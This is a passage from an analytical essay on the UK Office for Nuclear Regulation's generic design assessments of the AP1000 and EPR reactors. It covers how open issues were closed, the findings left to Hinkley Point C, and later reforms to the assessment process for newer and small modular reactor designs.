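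The inspector accepted both changes. The temperature target came from an American industry research body and was not a regulatory limit, and no UK rule set a duration beyond 72 hours. The heat exchanger would take more than 28 days to become completely uncovered on realistic assumptions, but on cautious ones the reactor would begin to warm up again after about seven days. Operators would then have to release pressure from the reactor so that water could flow in by gravity. The inspector acknowledged that operator actions were now more prominent in the safety case. This is a real retreat from the original claim, although a week gives operators a long time to prepare.

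ONR relied heavily on other people's assessments of this issue. The inspector used the contractor's report and a published evaluation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had run its own calculations, and concentrated on the parts specific to the UK. This avoided much duplicated work. But the inspector found the answer to whether the tank's water level might become too low for operators to depressurise the reactor safely only in American correspondence, not in the UK safety case. ONR called this a "slight shortfall" and closed the issue without assessment findings. Regulators from Canada, China, India, the UK and the United States later supported the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Common Position on AP1000 In-containment Refuelling Water Storage Tank (IRWST) Condensate Return* (2018).

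The downspouts and gutters would add little to the cost of a British plant, because nobody had yet ordered the parts. In China, builders had already installed some of the parts that needed changing.

### Did the vessels meet the code?

The issue on the main pressure vessels, SI-05, had looked fairly small in 2011. The safety case treats sudden failure of the reactor vessel or the pressuriser as so unlikely that it can be discounted, so compliance with a recognised design code is basic evidence. Westinghouse used the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It allows either "design by rule", which uses simple formulae to work out how thick the metal must be, or "design by analysis", which calculates the stresses in detail, usually with a computer model.

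In Step 4, ONR's contractor had found the calculations hard to follow, and those for a pressuriser nozzle contained errors. Westinghouse sent corrections and explanations too late for ONR to assess them fully. ONR was still confident enough to give interim confirmation, but it asked Westinghouse to support the rest of the review and to show that its checking process would reliably catch such errors.

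When the review resumed, the regulator's inspector and a new contractor, Frazer-Nash, found errors and inconsistencies in reports that Westinghouse had already formally checked and approved (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2017). Openings close together in a vessel can affect the stresses around one another, and it was unclear whether the calculations allowed for this. Some computer models simplified asymmetrical parts to two dimensions. Westinghouse could not assume that the detailed method would make up for mistakes in the simple one, because it had often used the simple method's results to decide what to include in the detailed model.

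The inspector concluded that most of the important points from Step 4 were still unresolved and that Westinghouse had not adequately shown that the two vessels met the code. This was a potential problem for the AP1000s under construction abroad, so ONR briefed the American and Chinese regulators, and Westinghouse also informed the Americans. Westinghouse convened an expert panel, which agreed with ONR's conclusions. It also began to rework the calculations for all the vessels in the same class and investigated why it had failed to deal with the comments from Step 4.

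US law required Westinghouse to decide whether the errors could create a "substantial safety hazard", which it would have to report. The company concluded that they could not, and reached the same conclusion for the Chinese plants. ONR agreed that Westinghouse had followed the American process correctly, but did not accept the result as proof that the vessels met the code, because the process allowed best estimates and engineering judgement.

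ONR extended its sample to the steam generator and the passive heat exchanger to restore its confidence. Some questions took several rounds to answer. For example, the inspector asked why the analysis of the reactor vessel's inlet nozzles, which carry the vessel's entire weight, had left out mechanical loads. ONR and the US regulator also coordinated inspections at Westinghouse's headquarters. ONR was eventually satisfied that the vessels it had sampled complied with the code, and that Westinghouse understood its organisational failings of 2011 and had acted on them.

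ONR still left substantial work to the future licensee, including detailed evidence that the methods of analysis did not underestimate the stresses in the most important vessels. That evidence is closely related to the main concern of the original issue, so ONR may have closed the issue a little early. ONR also found that Westinghouse did not check calculations for the most critical components any more rigorously than those for other components, and told the licensee to correct this.

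SI-05 is perhaps the best evidence from either reactor that a regulator can underestimate an open issue when it gives interim acceptance. In 2011 ONR thought the corrected report had fixed all the main errors and that ONR mostly needed time to finish reading it. The work ended with new calculations for vessels that ONR had not sampled when it raised the issue.

### Valves and modules

Other countries' work also helped with ME-01, the issue on the explosive squib valves. Westinghouse ran a common test programme for the Chinese and American plants and drew on it in its UK submissions. The US regulator observed some of ONR's meetings with Westinghouse and gave ONR its final report on the tests.

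A squib valve that fires unnecessarily can also cause an accident, because it may open the reactor's cooling circuit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation dealt with this under a separate issue, CI-04, and concluded that, with a safeguard added for the UK plant, such events were unlikely enough to fall outside the design basis.

ONR also closed CE-01 and CE-02, the issues left over from the dispute about the steel-and-concrete modules. By then its staff could see AP1000s under construction through an international working group of regulators, whose meetings included visits to building sites at Sanmen and Haiyang in China and at VC Summer in the United States.

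### "To a certain extent"

Westinghouse also had to produce an acceptable safety report, because the interim confirmation referred to the 2009 version, which had been superseded. It set out to update all 28 chapters and expected inspectors to assess each one formally within three months, but they were too busy with the technical issues. In the summer of 2016 ONR carried out a quicker "health check", in which inspectors rated each relevant chapter red, amber or green on 14 questions. Every chapter but one received at least one red, and the overall score was 42%. The worst shortfalls were in the chapters on internal hazards, control and instrumentation, and reactor chemistry.

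Westinghouse submitted the final report about six months later. Inspectors were generally satisfied, to varying degrees, with the chapters in their own fields. ONR did not have time to review the revised report as a whole. It based its acceptance on the inspectors' views of the chapters, the closure of the other issues, Westinghouse's quality control, and a set of tables linking regulatory questions and design changes to the text.

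In its summary, ONR wrote that its comments on the 2010 draft "have been addressed to a certain extent". It found the report acceptable for closing GDA, but warned that a licensee would have "a great deal of work" to do before it could support a request to start construction. This is weak approval for the main document of a safety case. The lack of a complete review is also troubling, because ONR had objected in 2008 that the first version was not a coherent whole. Chapters that are adequate individually may still contradict each other or leave gaps.

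Westinghouse supplied the final version of the master list of documents on 23 March 2017, two days after the date ONR gives for the last formal closure. This probably made no practical difference, because the inspector had sampled a January draft and found no errors.

### How much did the design change?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stated in its summary that Westinghouse had put forward no "new, significant (category 1 or 2)" design enhancements in the closure phase. This is hard to reconcile with other passages in its reports. ONR accepted 72 changes in those categories during that phase, including the new downspouts and gutters. On its website, ONR also says that Westinghouse "proposed additional modifications" to address the issues.

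After its review of Fukushima, Westinghouse also proposed better flood protection for emergency batteries, more connections for water supplies and a stronger power supply for the communication system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA close-out for the AP1000® Pressurised Water Reactor* (2017) describes how Westinghouse added redundant sensor channels to the back-up system that shuts the reactor down if the main protection system fails. This allowed staff to maintain the back-up system without taking it out of service while the reactor was running.

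ONR's statement makes more sense if "new" refers to ideas that first arose from the UK close-out. Westinghouse had developed the condensate changes for all AP1000s and had already proposed them in the United States and China. ONR had raised its concerns about the back-up system in Step 4. Most of the 72 significant changes dated from before the new reference point of January 2015. ONR said the changes in the design reference came from routine development, testing requirements and lessons from plants under construction.

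Even on that reading, the statement understates the role of ONR's own questions. ONR shared its concern about condensate with the other regulators at the end of Step 4, and Westinghouse then started the work that led to the new downspouts. It would be more accurate to say that the basic design stayed the same while Westinghouse made a considerable number of safety-related changes to it, many of them before it returned to the UK.

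### Acceptance in the week of a bankruptcy

The Chief Nuclear Inspector, Richard Savage, confirmed the decision to accept the AP1000 on 24 March 2017. The Environment Agency's *Statement of design acceptability* (2017) is dated 28 March. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States on 29 March, after heavy losses on its American reactor projects. According to *Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (Savage, 2017), ONR's summary report was due to be published on 30 March, six days after Savage confirmed the decision.

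In the foreword to the summary, Savage called the acceptance a significant milestone for Moorside and expected NuGen to apply for a site licence later that year. But Toshiba no longer wanted to build nuclear plants abroad. It tried to sell NuGen to the Korea Electric Power Corporation, which had its own reactor design. No sale followed, and in November 2018 Toshiba announced that it would wind NuGen up. No company has started building an AP1000 in Britain. The confirmation is valid until March 2027, and the regulators can extend it after a review.

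## What did closure leave unsettled, and what happened at Hinkley Point C?

When ONR closed the last GDA Issue, more than 700 assessment findings remained on each reactor. NNB GenCo, the EDF company that holds the site licence for Hinkley Point C, became responsible for resolving those on the EPR. ONR did not consent to pouring any concrete for the nuclear island there until November 2018, almost six years after the EPR received its full design acceptance confirmation. By September 2024, ONR had closed nearly two-thirds of the EPR findings. NNB GenCo had also redesigned parts of the reactor that ONR had accepted in 2012, and was publicly linking some 7,000 design changes to British regulations.

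### Findings, minor shortfalls and exclusions

ONR (2017) put the EPR's total at 716 findings. It had recorded 484 by December 2011, so the close-out phase added about 230, or more than seven for each issue closed. ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) gives 708 for the AP1000, of which 112 came from the close-out, or about two for each issue. (With the 587 recorded in 2011 this makes 699, so the AP1000 counts do not quite match.)

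The difference may mean that ONR left more work to the licensee when it closed the EPR's issues, which would fit the pace of late 2012. But findings vary greatly in importance, and some describe work that any nuclear builder would have to do. *Outstanding GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2020), ONR's reply to a freedom-of-information request, therefore advises against comparing the totals for different designs.

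ONR also recorded 27 "minor shortfalls" for the AP1000, and the licensee does not have to take any specific action on them. A gap counted as a minor shortfall if it did not undermine ONR's confidence in the design, impair its understanding of the risks, or call for a design change or more substantiation.

A finding does require action. In the AP1000 summary, ONR said that a matter would generally become a finding if one or more of these applied:

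- the answer needs information about a particular site;
- it depends on the licensee's design choices;
- it concerns features or choices specific to the operator;
- it depends on how the licensee organises itself;
- the plant has to reach some stage of construction or commissioning first;
- the answer needs more design detail than ONR can reasonably expect in GDA, such as information from a supplier.

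These totals count only findings, so they omit the subjects that ONR and the designers had left out of the assessment. Some of these subjects were large. In civil engineering, ONR had looked only at the nuclear island buildings, and had not considered the thickness of the concrete raft beneath them. It had not assessed the foundations of other buildings or site-specific structures such as the pump house.

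### Should some findings have been issues?

All six criteria concern who can settle a matter and when, not how serious it is. A serious weakness can therefore be a finding if resolving it depends on a site or a supplier. The test in the 2010 guidance was instead whether the matter was critical to starting construction of the nuclear island.

ONR's own deadlines for the EPR are hard to reconcile with that test. ONR wanted the licensee to close 42 findings before pouring the first safety-related concrete anywhere on the site, and another 118 before pouring the nuclear island concrete. These 160 findings are more than a fifth of the EPR's total.

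There is a good explanation for many of these findings. A foundation has to suit the ground under it, and EDF and AREVA could not supply ground details for a hypothetical site. ONR could reasonably believe that a satisfactory answer existed and still want to see it before anyone poured the concrete. But this does not explain every finding. For example, ONR's question about whether the EPR's non-computerised back-up could share sensors with another safety system concerned the generic design.

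The reactor's insulation is a more worrying case because it turned out to need a large redesign. EDF and AREVA had proposed insulating the main reactor components with a fibrous material. If a pipe burst, the escaping water and steam could tear fibres loose. These might clog the filters for the emergency cooling water or get into the fuel, causing cooling that had worked at first to fail later. Sizewell B avoided the problem by using metal foil, and ONR learned from other regulators that other modern designs had also moved away from fibre.

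ONR (2024) reports that the designers had done a good deal of testing and that it expected them to resolve the matter. None of the 31 GDA Issues was about insulation. After GDA, NNB GenCo decided to replace almost all the fibrous material inside the containment, and in 2020 it asked ONR to agree to the change. By then, NNB GenCo had held consent for the nuclear island concrete for more than a year.

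NNB GenCo has described this as a multi-year recovery project. The metal insulation takes up more room, so the company had to change the layout of equipment. It also had to redesign the filters and retest the pumps with the new kind of debris. But it told ONR that the effect on the building work was manageable, which gives some support to the view that the matter did not have to be settled before construction. EDF has since adopted a similar solution for the EPR2, its next design for France.

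ONR published the findings in its detailed reports, but anyone who read the list of 31 issues in 2011 to learn where the EPR might need expensive redesign would not have found the insulation on it.

### Seventeen deadlines

ONR gave each of the EPR's findings a deadline before it had a real construction schedule, choosing from 17 points in the construction of a future station. The licensee's eventual schedule had four hold points, so most of ONR's deadlines did not match any of them. ONR called the arrangement "unhelpful" in the AP1000 summary.

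After a workshop with the industry, ONR stopped setting these deadlines for new designs. The licensee now decides when to resolve each finding, and discusses the timing with ONR when they agree the construction schedule under Licence Condition 19.

The older deadlines still apply at Hinkley Point C, although ONR has agreed to change some of them. For example, ONR had tied 64 findings, most about structural integrity, to the installation of the reactor vessel. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the report on NNB GenCo's request to install the first vessel, records that ONR had deferred 15 of these because the work they described was not due until after the vessel was in place. ONR had closed the other 49.

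The new method is an improvement, because a deadline is of little use if it falls before the evidence can exist. It does risk letting a licensee move a date simply because it is running late. ONR can guard against this by refusing consent for the next stage, but only if it is willing to stop work over an unfinished finding.

### From the site licence to the nuclear island

ONR granted the site licence on 26 November 2012, when at least one GDA Issue was still open. This did not break the rule on construction, which applied only to building the nuclear island. (ONR's 2017 report dates the licence to December, but its other accounts give November.)

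For the next four years, nobody asked to start building. *Hinkley Point C*, a page on ONR's website, dates EDF's final investment decision to July 2016. The government approved the project that September. In October ONR formally required NNB GenCo to obtain ONR's consent at two points, the first safety-related concrete and the nuclear island concrete. ONR later added other points.

| Stage of construction | ONR's decision | Findings ONR had tied to it | Their status at the time |
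|---|---|---|---|
| First safety-related concrete | Consent, March 2017 | 42 | Closed, or making adequate progress |
| Nuclear island concrete, unit 1 | Consent, November 2018 | 118 | Most closed, a small number open or deferred |
| Reactor vessel, unit 1 | Report recommending consent, February 2025 | 64 | 49 closed, 15 deferred |

In March 2017, ONR announced the first consent, which was for the "technical galleries" (ONR, 2017). These are mostly underground concrete structures that carry cooling water, gases and electricity between buildings. World Nuclear News reported on 28 March that the consent did not cover all of the construction (*Hinkley Point C gets go-ahead for construction*, 2017). Three days later, EDF Energy confirmed that it had poured the first concrete (*EDF sets out progress at Hinkley Point C new nuclear power station*, 2017).

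The galleries are fairly simple, but they limit where other buildings can go and how much room there is for pipes and cables. ONR had already given the design full confirmation, but NNB GenCo's first safety submission did not satisfy ONR's specialists in external hazards, civil engineering or radioactive waste, and the company had to provide further justification before ONR would consent.

ONR allowed NNB GenCo to submit an "interim closure form" to record progress on a finding that was not yet ready to close. In effect, NNB GenCo had to either close a finding by the required point or show that the work was going well enough. NNB GenCo also brought forward 82 findings that ONR had not tied to this stage, either to close them early or to show progress.

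The nuclear island consent was more important because it let NNB GenCo pour the raft that supports the reactor, the fuel building and the buildings housing the four safety trains. The raft is up to about four metres thick. Once poured, it largely fixes the space and strength available for everything above it.

ONR (2018) acknowledged that fixing the design of the raft might rule out safety improvements that later studies showed to be reasonable. Its specialists thought this risk was acceptably small. NNB GenCo's main safety report did not sufficiently justify starting this work, so the company wrote a supplementary one. For a few of the 118 findings, ONR had rejected full closure or was still seeking clarification, but it was content for NNB GenCo to finish them after the pour.

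Some of the questions raised by ONR's outside contractor were also unanswered. ONR did not consider them significant enough to withhold permission and recorded them as "regulatory issues" to follow up, according to Contracts Finder's *Provision of technical support in the closure of regulatory issues*, the specification for a later support contract. At a licensed site, this term covers anything that might affect compliance, graded on four levels, so it is much broader than the Regulatory Issues of the design assessment.

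ONR kept its promise about the nuclear island, but the promise was barely tested. The EPR's issues had been closed for almost six years when NNB GenCo asked for consent, and no company ever held a licence to build an AP1000. ONR has therefore never had to refuse a licensee that was ready to pour concrete for the nuclear island while a GDA Issue was open. In 2018 it did face a licensee with a few overdue findings, and it let the work go ahead.

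### The findings still open

ONR has published several counts of the findings at Hinkley Point C, mostly in answer to freedom-of-information requests. The later counts are in its *Hinkley Point C* (2022) and *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024).

| Date | Findings open |
|---|---|
| End of GDA | 716 |
| March 2020 | About 430 |
| 15 December 2020 | 383 |
| 15 August 2022 | 328 |
| 11 September 2024 | 255 |

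Between December 2020 and September 2024, ONR closed just under three findings a month. At that rate the last would close in about 2032, but this is not a forecast, because many findings need evidence from commissioning tests and may close in batches. ONR makes the same point, and adds that the number of open findings does not reliably measure the design's maturity.

That is fair, but it makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. ONR has said that NNB GenCo dealt with the more significant findings first and is making good progress on the rest. It used identical words in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so it is unclear how far each reply reflects a fresh assessment.

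The reactor vessel also had problems that were not on the list of findings. Japan Steel Works' manufacturing records for some nuclear forgings contained irregularities, and the French factory that made the vessel had earlier quality shortfalls. ONR had not assessed these matters in GDA, which excluded quality assurance for equipment manufacture. When the vessel left the factory in November 2022, NNB GenCo listed 20 open points. Six were still open when ONR considered installation, and the company was due to resolve them before hot testing of the reactor systems.

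ONR required formal consent for lifting the vessel into place because it wanted more evidence about the vessel's quality, and because a published report would let the public see why it was confident in such an important component. It would probably not have required consent for the lift alone.

NNB GenCo has kept the non-computerised back-up in the design, which was one of the main promises from the dispute over the EPR's computers. ONR now also values the back-up because a cyber-attack on the computer systems would not disable it. The overall arrangement of the control and protection systems has changed little since 2012.

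ONR overstates the benefit, however, when it writes in its 2024 review that "common cause failures are eliminated from the design". Using different technologies reduces the chance that one fault will disable every system, but cannot eliminate it. In 2012, all the protection systems still relied on a single plant measurement for many actions.

The 50,000 statistical tests of the protection software are due before the licensee raises the reactor's power. In June 2026 the station was still under construction, so the tests were not yet due. ONR's 2024 review discusses the protection systems at length but gives no test results, so it does not show whether the software can meet the reliability claimed for it.

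ONR has continued to check how NNB GenCo keeps track of unfinished work. In January 2026 its inspectors looked at how the company manages requirements, commitments and actions (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026). In June they looked at how it tracks design changes during installation and commissioning (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026, a separate summary with the same title). ONR rated both areas green. These ratings are evidence that the company has a sound system for tracking outstanding work, but not evidence about how well it resolves the issues involved.

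### The dispute over 7,000 design changes

In January 2024 NNB GenCo announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer. In an accompanying newsletter, it said the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations", with 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists repeated the figures and increasingly named ONR as the sole cause. ONR reviewed the matter and published its response that October.

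ONR could not find out exactly what the 7,000 changes were. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018, and that NNB GenCo specified another 2,000 at the detailed design stage in 2019. All came after GDA, in which ONR had accepted only 82 design changes.

NNB GenCo sorts its changes by impact. Only 7% of those made during detailed design were in the top category, which would be about 140 of the 2,000. Even that category includes expensive changes unrelated to nuclear safety, and many low-impact changes affect only documents. ONR therefore expects that its own requirements account for a small percentage of the total.

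This is plausible, but ONR has no breakdown of the 5,000 earlier changes and based its view of them on the later ones. The two groups may well differ. The earlier changes date from basic design, when engineers would have worked out the consequences of what ONR and the designers had agreed in GDA, so a larger share of them could have come from regulation. The figure of 82 is not a fair comparison either, because a single entry, such as the new back-up system, could lead to many changes to rooms, cables and cooling.

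ONR has a stronger case on the concrete. NNB GenCo told it that the main civil works needed about 21% more concrete than a 2010 estimate. ONR calculates that the building changes it influenced, mainly to the safeguard and diesel buildings, added less than 5% to the concrete and steel. Much of the rest probably came from ground conditions, site-specific buildings and lessons from other EPRs. Some changes also met requirements of the Environment Agency or the Health and Safety Executive, which would count as "British regulations" but not as ONR's rules.

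NNB GenCo identified several groups of changes that it thought had resulted from ONR's regulation, including changes to the control systems, ventilation and insulation, and the extra proof required for components that must not fail. ONR replied that these changes were proportionate and that foreign regulators had sometimes wanted similar ones. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, for example, already had a non-computerised back-up when ONR was assessing the British design.

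ONR also pointed out that the companies never argued that any change would cost grossly more than it was worth, although the law allowed them to. This is weak evidence in ONR's favour, because EDF wanted approval by the end of 2012 and arguing over a requirement might have taken longer than accepting it. The full cost was also unknown at the time. ONR accepts that the changes have taken more effort than EDF and AREVA estimated during GDA.

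### Did early assessment prevent late redesign?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation said when it confirmed the EPR design in 2012 that settling safety questions early should lead to "more predictable and achievable schedules for the construction phase". In its 2024 review, it found that the changes it examined were identified early and had "remained largely unchanged since 2012". That description fits the back-up system but not the ventilation.

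The ventilation cools the rooms that contain the control and safety equipment. ONR closed the GDA Issue on this and other essential support systems in 2012, but wrote in the 2024 review that NNB GenCo had "ultimately addressed" the gap in the safety case after GDA.

NNB GenCo set up a task force in 2015 to find even a conceptual solution. It then redesigned parts of the safeguard buildings, added back-up ventilation and found new suppliers for some equipment. The number of protection system cabinets rose from 18 to 36, which left more heat for the ventilation to remove. The company also had to allow for the local climate and hotter weather in future, which a generic assessment could not fully cover.

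When ONR consented to the nuclear island concrete in 2018, NNB GenCo was still seeking ONR's approval for the ventilation redesign and had not produced all the supporting evidence. The same was true of further changes to the fuel pool and its connecting compartments, the subject of another GDA Issue that ONR had closed in 2012. In both cases, the designers had changed the design enough for ONR to close the issue, but NNB GenCo still had years of design work to do.

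ONR had at least identified these problems long before construction. NNB GenCo could redesign the ventilation before it poured concrete for the nuclear island, when it only had to change drawings. Some of that time, however, came from the long wait for an investment decision rather than from GDA. ONR had raised the insulation concern just as early, but NNB GenCo did not submit the formal change until after the pour.

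The cost increases and delays announced in 2024 do not show that GDA failed, because nobody knows how the project would have gone without it. The same problems might have emerged later and been more expensive to fix. But the record does not show that full confirmation had settled the design. ONR had judged that the EPR could be made safe enough, and NNB GenCo still had to find out how much work that would take.

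## Has the regulator kept interim acceptance in later assessments?

ONR has kept the interim confirmation in its rules, but it appears not to have given one since December 2011. The next two reactors it assessed went straight to full confirmation, and it now expects a close-out phase only "by exception". Companies with less developed designs can stop earlier and receive a statement that lists the gaps without accepting the design. The regulators are rewriting the process so that they can assess a reactor in two years, and their published plans leave the future of the interim stage open.

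### The rules of 2019 and 2024

*New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance for requesting parties, reduced GDA from four steps to three. ONR and the requesting party agree the scope and timetable in Step 1. ONR looks for fundamental obstacles in Step 2 and examines a sample of the detailed case in Step 3. A complete design that reaches the end of Step 3 can still receive full, interim or no confirmation, the same three outcomes as in the 2010 rules.

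The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) also keeps the conditions for an interim confirmation almost word for word. ONR must still be "largely satisfied" and have a credible resolution plan for every GDA Issue.

The stated restriction on construction is now wider than in 2010, when it applied to the nuclear island. ONR will not consider permission for any nuclear safety-related construction while a GDA Issue is open. At Hinkley Point, this would have covered the technical galleries as well as the reactor buildings.

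However, permission to build is now less closely tied to full confirmation. HSE wanted a full confirmation before it would consider consent, whereas ONR now says it would take a valid interim confirmation into account when a licensee asks to start building. Resolving the issues within GDA is optional and needs ONR's agreement. A licensee could presumably resolve them at the site stage instead, and build a reactor whose design never received full confirmation. ONR does not say this explicitly, and nobody has tried it.

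The guidance also reflects the experience of the AP1000, although ONR does not name it there. ONR warns that during a long pause after an interim confirmation, the designer will probably keep changing the design while codes and good practice evolve, which can complicate and extend the remaining work. It expects close-out to follow soon after the interim confirmation but still sets no deadline.

ONR's main remedy is to catch problems earlier. Before each step, the requesting party has to assess its own readiness, and ONR then holds a "readiness review" of the company's work so far and its ability to supply what the next step needs. No step can begin until every technical topic is ready. If the documents aren't good enough, ONR can delay the next step, and it will stop the assessment if the company does not accept the consequences of the delay. Late documents accounted for several of the issues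 on the 2011 lists, so these checks address one of the main causes.

### Two reactors that went straight to full confirmation

The UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor from Hitachi-GE, entered GDA in 2013 under the old four-step process. ONR raised two Regulatory Issues. One was about how Hitachi-GE identified and justified its "source terms", the radioactive material that the safety and environmental cases must account for. The other was about its probabilistic safety analysis, where ONR saw a "serious regulatory shortfall".

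ONR closed the first Regulatory Issue on the UK ABWR in 2016 and the second in 2017, during Step 4 and months before its decision, according to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017). By then, Hitachi-GE had completed its resolution plan and delivered an analysis covering the reactor, the spent fuel pool and other facilities. The regulators gave full confirmation that December, as they had expected, and this timetable left no time for a separate close-out phase.

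ONR accepted the AP1000 before work on its risk analysis was finished, but it received the main analysis for the ABWR before deciding on that design. This looks like a stricter approach, although ONR said only that the ABWR submission was enough "to meet the intent" of the Regulatory Issue, so some work may have remained.

The UK HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor proposed by CGN and EDF, entered GDA in 2017 and received full confirmation on 7 February 2022. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Active assessments*, which also lists completed ones, shows no interim confirmation for either the ABWR or the HPR1000. On its own, this is weak evidence that neither design received one, because the same list omits the two interim confirmations of 2011. But under the rules, ONR could not have given either design full confirmation while a GDA Issue was still open.

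Neither assessment took longer than the EPR's, which lasted almost five and a half years including close-out. This suggests that a regulator can finish the work before deciding without taking longer than it did with an interim stage. However, ONR was more experienced by then, so the comparison cannot show that the interim stage wasted time.

### Is the interim stage worth keeping?

The best argument for keeping interim acceptance is that the alternatives can be worse. If an inspector reaches the end of Step 3 with a nearly complete case and two serious gaps, and ONR can't issue an interim confirmation, it has to prolong the assessment, refuse a design it expects to accept, or understate the gaps. An interim confirmation lets ONR describe the situation accurately. It also gives investors some certainty and confines the remaining work to a list, which is roughly how the EPR's close-out worked.

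The main drawback is the risk of a long assessment like the AP1000's, which lasted almost ten years. A designer who can count on an interim confirmation also has less reason to deliver everything on time.

Outsiders may also misunderstand an interim confirmation. In the 2019 and 2024 guidance, a full confirmation means ONR is confident that a company could build and operate the design in a way that is "acceptably safe and secure". An interim confirmation means ONR is confident that the design can be built and operated in a way that is "safe and secure". Someone who read only those two sentences could reasonably think the interim confirmation was the stronger one. The guidance then mentions the unresolved issues, but the headline judgement ought to reflect them.

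Keeping the interim stage for exceptional cases seems a sensible compromise, because ONR can still use it when necessary but designers cannot plan on getting it. But ONR has not defined which cases are exceptional, so if a politically important project ran late, it would be hard to tell from the guidance whether an interim confirmation was justified.

### Statements for less mature designs

The 2019 guidance also introduced the GDA statement, in which ONR gives its view of a design without confirming it. A company can agree at the start to finish after Step 2, or to submit only part of a plant for detailed assessment. In either case it cannot receive full confirmation, because ONR will not give it for an assessment narrower in scope than those of earlier designs.

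| Outcome | What ONR has assessed | How it records open matters | What remains for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confirmation | The whole generic design, in detail | Assessment findings | The findings and site-specific matters |
| Interim confirmation | The whole generic design, in detail | GDA Issues with resolution plans, and findings | The same, plus the GDA Issues |
| Step 3 statement | Major parts of the design, in detail | Gaps listed in the statement, and findings | The same, plus everything outside the agreed scope |
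| Step 2 statement | The fundamentals of the design | Regulatory Observations or Regulatory Issues | A detailed assessment equivalent to Step 3 |

ONR does not accept every request for a partial assessment. For example, it will not assess a control system by itself because it could not reach a balanced judgement without analysis of the plant around it. It also wants the design to be mature enough that its inspectors do not become part of the design team.

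Small modular reactors are smaller plants that companies intend to build largely from factory-made modules. Two of these designs have finished their assessments with Step 2 statements. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 received one in December 2025. Holtec's SMR-300, a plant with two reactors of about 320 megawatts each, followed in March 2026, when the Environment Agency published its own findings in *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300* (2026). The regulators concluded that the Holtec design could "potentially" be built, operated and decommissioned safely and securely, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*.

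A Step 2 statement has much in common with an interim confirmation. If ONR finds a shortfall, it raises a Regulatory Observation or, for a more serious one, a Regulatory Issue. The company can offer a resolution plan, and if the work will happen after GDA, ONR judges whether the plan is credible. If there is no plan, ONR records in the statement that it and the company have not agreed how to resolve the shortfall. A future licensee must resolve anything outstanding before nuclear construction can start.

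The company does not get acceptance. ONR says it will avoid repeating work where possible, but most of the detailed assessment is still to come and will probably reveal problems that nobody could have listed at Step 2. "Potentially capable" describes that position more accurately than "largely satisfied" would. It is also less useful to an investor, who learns that ONR has found no fundamental obstacle but not how much redesign the detailed evidence might require.

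### The Rolls-Royce design

Rolls-Royce SMR is the only small modular reactor company to have taken its design into Step 3, and it wants full confirmation. When the design completed Step 2 in July 2024, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026.

The Rolls-Royce SMR was still in Step 3 of the assessment in July 2026, and a public consultation will open in February 2027, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026). The agency makes its final decision only after considering the responses, as its *GDA Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* explains. An interim statement remains a possible outcome for a design with which the agency is "broadly content" and which has a credible plan for each remaining issue.

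On 2 September 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) raised a formal observation on the company's cyber security submissions, in *Cyber Security assessment submissions* (2025). The company now expected to make only limited progress on its cyber security risk assessment during the generic design assessment, so ONR found it "unclear" how it could meaningfully assess the design's cyber security or its resistance to attacks that combine cyber and physical methods.

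If that gap remained at the end of Step 3, it would test the present rules. ONR could wait for the missing work, or it could give an interim confirmation with cyber security as a GDA Issue, provided it found the plan credible. Leaving cyber security out of the assessment would probably rule out full confirmation. ONR has not said it expects any of these outcomes, and the company may yet supply the missing work.

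Commercial commitments have again come before the regulators' final decision. In April 2026, Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract with the state-owned company Great British Energy – Nuclear to deliver the UK's first small modular reactors, on Anglesey. As with the forgings for Hinkley Point C, this commitment makes the late discovery of a serious problem more expensive, although the regulators can still refuse permission to build.

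### The two-year target

The government wants quicker decisions. In February 2025 it commissioned a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. That November the taskforce called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The government published its plans in March 2026 and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time. ONR supports a proposed Commission for Nuclear Regulation and, as a first step towards it, is working on an arrangement in which one regulator takes the lead, according to its *ONR publishes annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026).

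The Office for Nuclear Regulation said in September 2025 that it expected revised guidance in early 2026. In May 2026, the regulators instead published some immediate changes and a plan for new guidance by spring 2027. The old processes remain valid for projects already in progress.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* sets out the May changes. The two-year target excludes Step 1, which becomes a separate period of preparation. Under the 2024 guidance, Steps 2 and 3 normally take three years together, so the target cuts that time by about a third. To meet it, the regulators are tightening the entry criteria for both steps. They want a stable design and a full set of documents at the start, and they warn that late or poor documents, or significant design changes, will lengthen the assessment.

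This differs from 2011, when the date was largely fixed and the regulators listed the unfinished work. If they keep to the new approach, they will need fewer interim confirmations, because incomplete designs will either wait to enter assessment or take longer to assess. But if ministers treat two years as a deadline, the regulators will be under pressure to list the remaining problems and announce an acceptance.

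Some of the designs now entering assessment will make the target hard to meet. *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in June that the regulators had started assessing Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor. In September the government told them to begin assessing X-energy's Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, according to *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (World Nuclear News, 2026). ONR warned in its 2024 guidance that a first-of-a-kind reactor without all its evidence ready would offer fewer opportunities to save time than a mature design that another regulator had already assessed.

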